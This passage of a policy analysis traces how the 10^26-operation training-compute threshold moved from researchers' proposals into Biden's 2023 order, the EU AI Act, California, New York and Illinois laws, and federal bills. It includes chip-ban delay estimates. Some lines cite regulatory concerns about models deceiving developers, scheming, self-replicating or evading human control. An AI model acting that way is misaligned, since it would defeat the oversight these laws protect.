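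These inputs are assumptions. The 20 percent reflects the support of the Pentagon and other departments, and the 35 percent reflects ChatGPT. The 25 percent allows for a compromise at the level of the A800, or for a delay until Trump takes office and starts trading chips for other things.

If the ban comes at all, the average delay is (0 × 20 + 1 × 35 + 2 × 20) ÷ 75 = 1 year. Counting each case in which it never comes as a delay of four years, roughly the time from October 2022 to the end of 2026, raises the average to 0.35 + 0.40 + (0.25 × 4) = 1.75 years, or 21 months.

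The table repeats the calculation for a reader who thinks the ban was coming anyway and for one who thinks it depended on the group. It also includes a calculation for the equipment controls. Every probability in the table is an assumption.

| Policy and assumed view | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Never | Average delay if it comes | Average delay, counting "never" as four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
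| Chip ban, middle view | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25% | 12 months | 21 months |
| Chip ban, coming anyway | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | 8 months | 10 months |
| Chip ban, dependent on the group | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 17 months | 32 months |
| Equipment controls | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 6 months | 8 months |

Estimates for the chip ban range from 10 to 32 months, mostly because of differences in the "never" column. Moving ten percentage points from 2022 to 2023 adds about a month to the average, while moving ten points from 2023 to "never" adds nearly four. Whether Commerce and Nvidia could have kept any ban weak indefinitely therefore matters more than whether ChatGPT would have led to a ban in early or late 2023. The H20 restriction and the defence bill are reasons to put the chance of that lower, and the H200 sales are a reason to put it higher.

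Counting "never" as four years is also generous, because the actual ban didn't last that long. BIS began to consider H200 sales in January 2026, 39 months after the October rule. Using 39 months instead of four years lowers the middle estimate from 21 months to about 19.

If the first ban had come a year later, Chinese companies could probably have gone on buying chips like the H800 for another year. Officials learned how to write the 2023 test by watching Nvidia get around the 2022 one, so a team writing its first rule in 2023 would probably have made a similar mistake and spent another year correcting it. If that first rule had arrived in October 2023 without the connection-speed loophole, Chinese companies would have gained little beyond a year of faster connections, because Nvidia could legally sell them the A800 and H800 until that month anyway.

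## How a training-compute threshold entered the 2023 executive order

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies to report any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Six months earlier Matheny, by then at RAND, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a similar reporting requirement under the law that the order relied on. His proposal was closer to the order than any published proposal for chip controls was to the controls that followed.

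### Why regulators count operations

A law on dangerous AI models has to tell companies in advance whether it applies to them, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and new abilities can surprise even the developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives arithmetic as an example. Early versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, when accuracy jumped. If the ability to help build a weapon appeared in the same way, a regulator who waited for test results would learn of it only after the company had the model.

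Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take, because they plan it to control the cost. An auditor can check the number afterwards. A high threshold also leaves out universities and small companies, which cannot afford such runs. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added that a company that can afford that much computing can also afford to comply with the law. Their white paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

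They considered other ways to define a dangerous model and found none fully satisfying. A regulator could list dangerous abilities, but a company would not know before training whether its next model would have them, and the regulator might keep lengthening the list. The law could instead cover any model likely to outperform the best one already proved safe. But a new algorithm or better data can improve a model without extra computing, so officials would have to examine a company's most secret methods to make the comparison.

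Anderljung and colleagues did not firmly recommend a compute threshold either. One drawback is that developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same performance. According to estimates in the law journal article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years (four doublings), a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 6 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 2^4), and would not have to report it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improved on standard tests, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation.

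### How researchers measured training runs

Choosing a sensible threshold required knowing how much computing had gone into training existing models, which companies rarely published. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated it for well-known systems in "AI and Compute" and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others published a larger data set, which showed a doubling about every six months since 2010. Several of them founded Epoch, a research group that keeps the data up to date and got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy.

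One way to estimate a training run is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they spent working. Another uses the model itself:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more operations, for about six in total. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

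OpenAI has not published those figures for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but Epoch estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold was about five times as high. Since the compute used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, companies could expect to reach the threshold with roughly their next generation of models.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, around 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. One chip would therefore need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million hours, to reach the threshold. A company with 25,000 of these chips could reach it in just under four months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

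Anderljung and colleagues put the cost at nearly $100 million or more. Very few American companies had probably spent that much on one run, according to Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*

### The proposals of 2023

Matheny raised the idea in Congress before he had a number for the threshold. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023, he recommended that the government consider tracking where AI hardware goes and "what it is being used for".

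That month *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a paper by a Harvard researcher, proposed a way to do such tracking. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check whether the recorded run could have produced the saved copies. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a model on chips unknown to the inspectors.

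Large runs are much easier to catch this way, because they occupy so many chips that even a small sample is likely to include one of them. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, but only 60 to have the same chance of catching a run slightly above 10^26 operations. He left the threshold as a variable and called for research on how to set it. For an illustrative threshold of 10^25 operations, he estimated that about 230 inspectors could police the limit worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs. The first kind of rule he thought governments could enforce through such inspections was a duty to report large training runs.

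In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This used an existing model as the limit instead of a number of operations. In April the institute published recommendations that included regulating access to large amounts of computing power.

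Matheny's 19 April testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. He did not define a bit operation, but he probably meant the number of operations multiplied by their bit length, as in BIS's chip score. If so, his training threshold was about 6 × 10^25 16-bit operations (10^27 ÷ 16), or three times GPT-4's estimated total.

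AI companies then asked for rules stricter than a reporting requirement. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most powerful models. He said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, though he would prefer one based on what models can do. He did not suggest a number. Microsoft also called for licences that month.

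On 22 June, Matheny repeated his proposal to the House science committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He kept the examples for chips and parameters but changed 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations, the number used in the order four months later.

In a July white paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. In an appendix, they gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold for regulation and suggested exempting all models below it so that small developers would not have to wonder whether the law applied to them.

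The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies on 21 July. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights, share information about risks and let outsiders test their models. The promises covered models more powerful than any then available, with GPT-4 and several others named for comparison. The commitments contained no compute threshold, although a month earlier Matheny had proposed one of 10^26.

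### What the order required

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The licensing system that Altman and others wanted would have needed a new law from Congress, and a reporting duty was close to the most that Biden could impose alone.

Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The order listed biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "self-replication or propagation" among the subjects of these tests.

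Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce was to define which models and clusters the duties covered, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the director of national intelligence. Until it did, the order set its own limits:

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold | Roughly equal to |
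|---|---|---|
| General models | 10^26 operations | 25,000 H100s for four months |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | 1,000 H100s for three days |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 H100s in one data centre |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $140,000, so the biological threshold did much less to exempt small developers, and a university laboratory or start-up could well have had to report.

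The cluster threshold was unusually high. A cluster that just met it could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days, at full speed, and in about a month at a realistic one. In October 2023 no company had announced a data centre with 100,000 H100s. A developer with 25,000 would have had to report a large enough model but not the cluster that trained it. (The order also did not specify a bit length. Counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, would have halved the number of chips.)

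### Who put it there

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order, according to the Politico Magazine profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed had spent years on children's privacy and the power of technology companies. He began to work seriously on generative AI in the spring of 2023, after a meeting with three experts from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up. They warned him that new tools could exploit holes in computer code and mimic a person's voice from three seconds of speech.

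Reed told his interviewer that voice cloning kept him up at night. He said the White House worried about home-made biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

The threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover the voice-cloning programs scammers use, which need far less computing. Reed's concerns explain why the White House wanted a broad order on AI, other parts of which deal with fraud and fake content, but not why the order included section 4.2. National security officials had more reason to want that section. Sullivan regularly attended the AI meetings that Reed chaired three times a week, and according to the profile, security officials worried that military uses of AI could spread to small countries and terrorists.

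RAND's testimony is much closer to section 4.2 than Reed's statements are. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office, gave the last of this testimony on 19 September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

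| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | White House, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Cluster threshold | 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 AI chips | about 100,000 H100s |
| Main duty on developers | report | report | secure models and submit to independent assessment | report |
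| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | none named | none named | Defense Production Act |

Alstott may have been following a draft of the order, but Matheny's April testimony came before the White House had asked companies for voluntary commitments. By June, Matheny had publicly proposed the duty, the legal basis and the training threshold.

The order's cluster threshold is also ten times higher than the one in Alstott's testimony and a hundred times higher than the one in Matheny's. The order sets a threshold for biological models, which none of the RAND testimony mentions. Alstott's biosecurity proposals concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. If RAND drafted the section, somebody else probably changed or added these numbers.

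Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter overstates how closely the order matches Alstott's six recommendations. Alstott wanted the government to require good security at companies with frontier models, and assessors to be able to hold back models that were not safe enough. The order only made companies describe their security and hand over their test results. Biden may not have had the legal power to go further, so the difference does not show that RAND lost an argument in the White House.

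According to the letter, the RAND staff who reportedly supplied drafts included its "senior information scientist", evidently Alstott. Matheny's part is less clear. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped to draft it. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked. Both statements could be true if Alstott and his colleagues did the drafting. But if policymakers asked for help, they probably already wanted a section on advanced models and needed somebody to work out the details.

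Some of the order's language closely resembles the July white paper. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities, the last of which was "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by its potential for "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order's other two examples, weapons made by non-experts and powerful cyberattacks, are also in the white paper, but the order omits the paper's example of personalised disinformation.

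Two groups of writers are unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently. It is nearly conclusive evidence that AI risk researchers influenced the definition, though it does not show who brought the phrase to the White House. The white paper was also revised in November, after the order came out, so any wording added then could have come from the order.

The order's mention of models that deceive their developers or copy themselves also suggests that AI risk research influenced it. Researchers had been writing about these risks for years, and officials who wanted only to stay ahead of China had no need to mention them.

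The number itself is weaker evidence that RAND supplied the threshold. The order does not explain why Biden's officials chose 10^26 or name the person who proposed it, and neither do RAND's statements, Cruz's letter or the profile of Reed. Anyone who looked at Epoch's data and wanted to exclude existing models but cover the next generation might have picked the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order had a 95 percent chance of using 10^26 if RAND supplied the threshold and a 50 percent chance if somebody else did. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that it was RAND at only about 66 percent.

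Buchanan could have supplied the threshold himself. He was the White House's special adviser on AI in 2023 and had written about the importance of computing power at CSET. The Washington Examiner documents on his hiring do not mention the threshold.

Whether the number came from Buchanan, Alstott or the white paper, it came from the same small network of people, so it is easier to credit the network than any one member. Alstott had worked in the same two White House offices as Matheny, and Anderljung and colleagues thanked Heim, Toner and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser for comments.

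### Would the order have had a threshold anyway?

Even without the researchers, the White House would probably have wanted some kind of reporting from AI companies. ChatGPT had alarmed the public, and a failed privacy bill in 2022 had convinced officials that Congress was too slow to regulate technology. In May 2023 the White House told the heads of four AI companies to return within a month with ideas for rules. By July the companies had promised to share information about risks, and making part of that promise compulsory was an obvious next step.

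Later events partly support this view. In 2026 the second Trump administration, which had no sympathy for AI risk researchers, also took an interest in testing the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that it was concerned mainly with immediate national security risks, after an uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model. In June the administration issued an order on the cybersecurity risks of such models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But the administration insisted in its fact sheet that the order created no mandatory licensing or permits, according to The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). So security concerns alone eventually led to government oversight, but almost three years after the 2023 order, when models had become much more dangerous.

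A compute threshold was less certain to appear in the order than a reporting duty. In July the White House had done without a threshold by comparing new models with existing ones. That works for a promise, but a company with a legal duty will want to know exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. Biden had asked his cabinet that summer to study how to classify the power of AI models, so officials were looking for a way to measure this. They could have got one from Altman, who had told the Senate that compute was the easiest measure, or from BIS, which already judged chips by their processing power.

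The alternatives had drawbacks that officials would soon have noticed. If they had used parameter count, as Matheny suggested for trained models, developers could have avoided the duty by training a smaller model on more text. A list of named companies would have missed new ones. So even without RAND, the order would more likely than not have had a compute threshold, perhaps with a different number.

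Removing the whole network is a much bigger change. There would have been no Epoch data set to show where 10^26 fell, no white paper, and probably no Buchanan in the White House. Officials could still have asked OpenAI or Google how large their training runs were, but those companies would have had a stake in the answer. The most likely result would have been a reporting duty with a vaguer definition of the models it covered and no mention of their escaping human control.

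### The proposed rule and the revocation

Commerce collected some information from developers through a survey in early 2024. On 9 September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they had started a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. They would then have to answer detailed questions from BIS about security and testing. BIS kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations a second but tripled the required connection speed to 300 gigabits a second. It dropped the separate threshold for biological models. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

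BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which by outside estimates took several times 10^26 operations to train.

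## Compute thresholds in state, European and proposed federal law

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the only federal duty that depended on a model's training compute. By then, California legislators had copied the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into a bill, and by the end of 2026 three states had put that threshold into law. The European Union had adopted a lower threshold.

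| Law or proposal | Training compute | Added money test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | in force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | safety plan, ability to shut a model down, audits | vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties | publish a safety plan, report incidents | in force since January 2026 |
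| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | as in California | similar to California's | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | as in California | similar, plus a yearly outside audit | takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | $50 million annual revenue; $500 million for the heavier duties | similar, plus audits by licensed verifiers | discussion draft, June 2026 |
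| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | similar, plus emergency powers for the government | referred to House committees in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | none | none | voluntary early access for the government | in force |

AI risk organisations helped bring about both Californian bills. Most of the later American texts are copies, so six uses of 10^26 are not six separate pieces of evidence that the researchers had influence.

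### Europe's lower number

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause in AI training, soon began lobbying to include them. After ChatGPT came out, few people in Brussels still thought the Act could leave out general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all foundation models, without a compute threshold.

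In October Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, proposed stricter rules for only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and asked for codes of conduct instead. Two promising start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, opposed binding rules. In December, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order, the negotiators agreed on special duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

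The Commission said this threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It was also high enough to exclude everything Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released, which probably made it easier for the French and German governments to accept.

The published texts don't show who proposed 10^25, and the Act's wording differs from that of Biden's order, so there is little evidence that AI risk researchers supplied the number. Their ideas are easier to recognise in the Act's preamble, which lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible dangers.

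A model above the threshold is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models, but its developer can try to show that it isn't, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. The Commission can also impose the duties on a sufficiently capable model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training compute. Developers must include the computing used to generate artificial training data as well as the main training run. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be 10^25 operations.

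That month a panel of outside experts also finished a code of practice that tells developers how to comply. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of human extinction, chaired one of its working groups. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier AI, was vice-chair of another. AI risk researchers therefore had a documented role in the European duties, regardless of who chose the compute threshold.

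### The sponsors of SB 1047

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it helps draft the text and campaigns for it. The Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded. In 2023 the non-profit had organised a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with many harms of AI, and Economic Security California Action, which works on inequality and corporate power.

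No law involving compute had clearer direct involvement from an AI risk organisation than SB 1047. But the bill took its threshold from Biden's order, which covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and used the same words.

The bill's requirements for developers were new. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not.

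Wiener later limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. This changed little in 2024, since a run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. But if the price of computing had fallen by 30 percent, the bill would not have covered a model trained with just over the threshold amount of compute.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics complained that officials could not add other measures to the threshold as the technology changed, so the bill might eventually have covered routine models while missing small ones with dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the bill in September, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

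### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured training compute over other measures of a model's cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with measures not based on cost.

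LawAI, a non-profit that studies the law of advanced AI, commented on the group's draft. Although its director had co-written the law journal article on compute thresholds, LawAI warned that a threshold could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. It predicted that provisions for updating the threshold would drop out of Californian bills "without key champions".

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the phrase about 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million cost test from the definition. Two of the earlier bill's sponsors returned, and the third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, whose founders include Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy programme officer. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) also lists Anthropic among the supporters.

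California requires every company that trains a model above 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The possible causes include loss of control, which the law describes as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. BIS had left this risk out when it gave its reasons for the chip rules.

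The sponsors lost a good deal on the way. The committee's analysis records these changes, made to satisfy opponents:

- The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030.
- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. LawAI's prediction also came true. From 2027, the state's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

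The sponsors seem to have had the most influence over whether California enacted a law about AI catastrophes at all, since few other groups were asking for one. The companies had more influence than the sponsors over how strict it was.

### New York and Illinois copy California

New York's RAISE Act began with a stronger definition. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, combined 10^26 operations with the $100 million cost test from SB 1047. They also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, because a distilled model can have much of the large model's ability and still fall far below any compute threshold.

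Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In March 2026 they removed the cost test and the rule on distillation and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Act therefore no longer exempts a model for being cheap to train, but it also no longer covers a small model distilled from a dangerous one.

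Illinois followed with its own law in July. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that legislators had modelled the bill on those in California and New York. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

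The main addition was a yearly audit by an independent firm for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws but failed to get them. So advocates were still influencing what the laws required after the definition had become routine.

Companies also had reason to like states copying one another, because a developer subject to several states' laws would rather work with a single definition. MultiState reported that OpenAI had endorsed the states' common approach as the basis of a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

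The laws also have defenders well outside the AI risk network. John Bailey argued in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory transparency is the right first step because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. His argument supports disclosure in general and doesn't depend on the 10^26 threshold.

### From the states to Congress

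Some members of Congress proposed the threshold before any state made it law. In April 2024 four senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, published a plan to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Romney and others turned the plan into a bill that December. One of the bill's findings cites the September 2023 hearing at which RAND's Jeff Alstott testified about models of that size. The bill never became law, but it has a more direct link to a researcher than any of the state laws.

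In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the dangers the department would look for. Researchers use the term "scheming" for a model hiding its aims from its developers.

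The most serious federal attempt began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its rules for advanced models "closely track" those of the three states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have made such rules national and, in return, barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

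That bargain divided the sponsors from the people who had campaigned for such laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that he welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states. Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake".

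On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has a Republican sponsor, and its definition of a frontier model repeats the key phrase from Biden's order, which a Republican president had revoked. Unlike the June draft, the bill also includes California's category of incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

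The bill states that later training counts toward the compute threshold. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring it under the law.

The bill relies more on revenue and spending than the state laws do to decide which duties a developer has. Its heavier duties, including a yearly audit, would apply to developers that over three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up that spent $3 billion on training and had $60 million in revenue would be exempt from California's heavier duties but not from these. The strictest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and companies in it would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess their safety continuously. The Republican Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said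 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the aim was to regulate only a "handful of companies".

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power closer to Alstott's 2023 proposal than anything in Biden's order was. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the state rules the bill is meant to displace. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

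### Trump's order measures hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It creates a category called the "covered frontier model" but sets no compute threshold for it. Officials are to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to qualify.

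The threshold is therefore based on capability. The order leaves the level to officials, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the term as undefined and gave 1 August as the deadline for setting the level.

Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

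This shows that a government can single out the most powerful models without counting operations. Trump's officials were worried about one danger, and they could test for it directly once a model existed. Companies take part voluntarily, so they don't need to know in advance whether the category will include their next model. But a secret test would be a poor basis for a law with fines of $1 million a day, such as the FRONTIER Act.

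The compute threshold therefore seems to have a hold on legislators because it solves a drafting problem. Where the problem doesn't arise, officials with no attachment to the idea have done without it. (The same administration did put a limit on processing power into an export rule that November.)

Anderljung and his co-authors had also considered defining models by their abilities, so Executive Order 14409 is not a rejection of what the researchers wanted.

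### Does training compute measure danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, she noted that Falcon 180B, released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters, but within a year Meta's Llama 3 8B did better on standard tests with only 8 billion.

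The example is somewhat less damaging than it looks, because a model's size is not its training compute. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Falcon therefore took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. Llama was 22 times smaller but used about a fifth as much computing. Training compute is still a rough measure, since it ranks Falcon, the weaker model, about five times higher.

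Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model's performance after training, for instance by using more computing power on each answer. None of that computing counts towards a training threshold. Models that reason at length before answering have since become standard, which strengthens her objection. She suggested adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

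Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that whether a model is dangerous depends on how people use it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a brochure or a virus. If they are right, better measurements of models would not help much, and governments should concentrate on defences such as email filters. Their argument works well for fraud but less well for a model that evades its developer's control, which can cause harm without a malicious user.

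Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied to criticism of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defended it as a first filter that lets regulators identify, cheaply and in advance, which few models to examine closely. They argued that tests of those models, rather than compute, should then determine the developer's duties.

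This is a good defence of the European law, which lets a developer contest its model's classification and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. It is a weaker defence of the American laws, because legislators kept the filter but mostly left out the second stage. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, whatever its capabilities, and no official can designate it as one. But the American laws attach light duties to the filter, so misclassifying a model burdens its developer less than it would have under SB 1047.

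Companies can also exploit vague rules about what to count, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which proposed common accounting standards. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposed avoiding the problem by regulating large AI companies as a whole, much as governments regulate banks. Similarly, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

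The number of models above each threshold keeps growing. Epoch had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by the middle of 2025, and there must be many more now. Grok 3 was the first above 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so there are probably a few dozen at most in December 2026. Nobody can give an exact count, because the leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

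The center concludes that a rule meant for a few exceptional models will soon cover hundreds of ordinary ones. Revenue and spending tests reduce this problem by exempting small companies from the heavier duties. But thresholds also increasingly miss capable models, because algorithms keep improving. A developer can now match what 10^26 operations would have produced in late 2023 with far less computing, possibly less than even the European threshold.

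The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, whereas Anderljung and his co-authors had suggested lowering thresholds as algorithms improved.

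## Cloud customer checks and remote access controls

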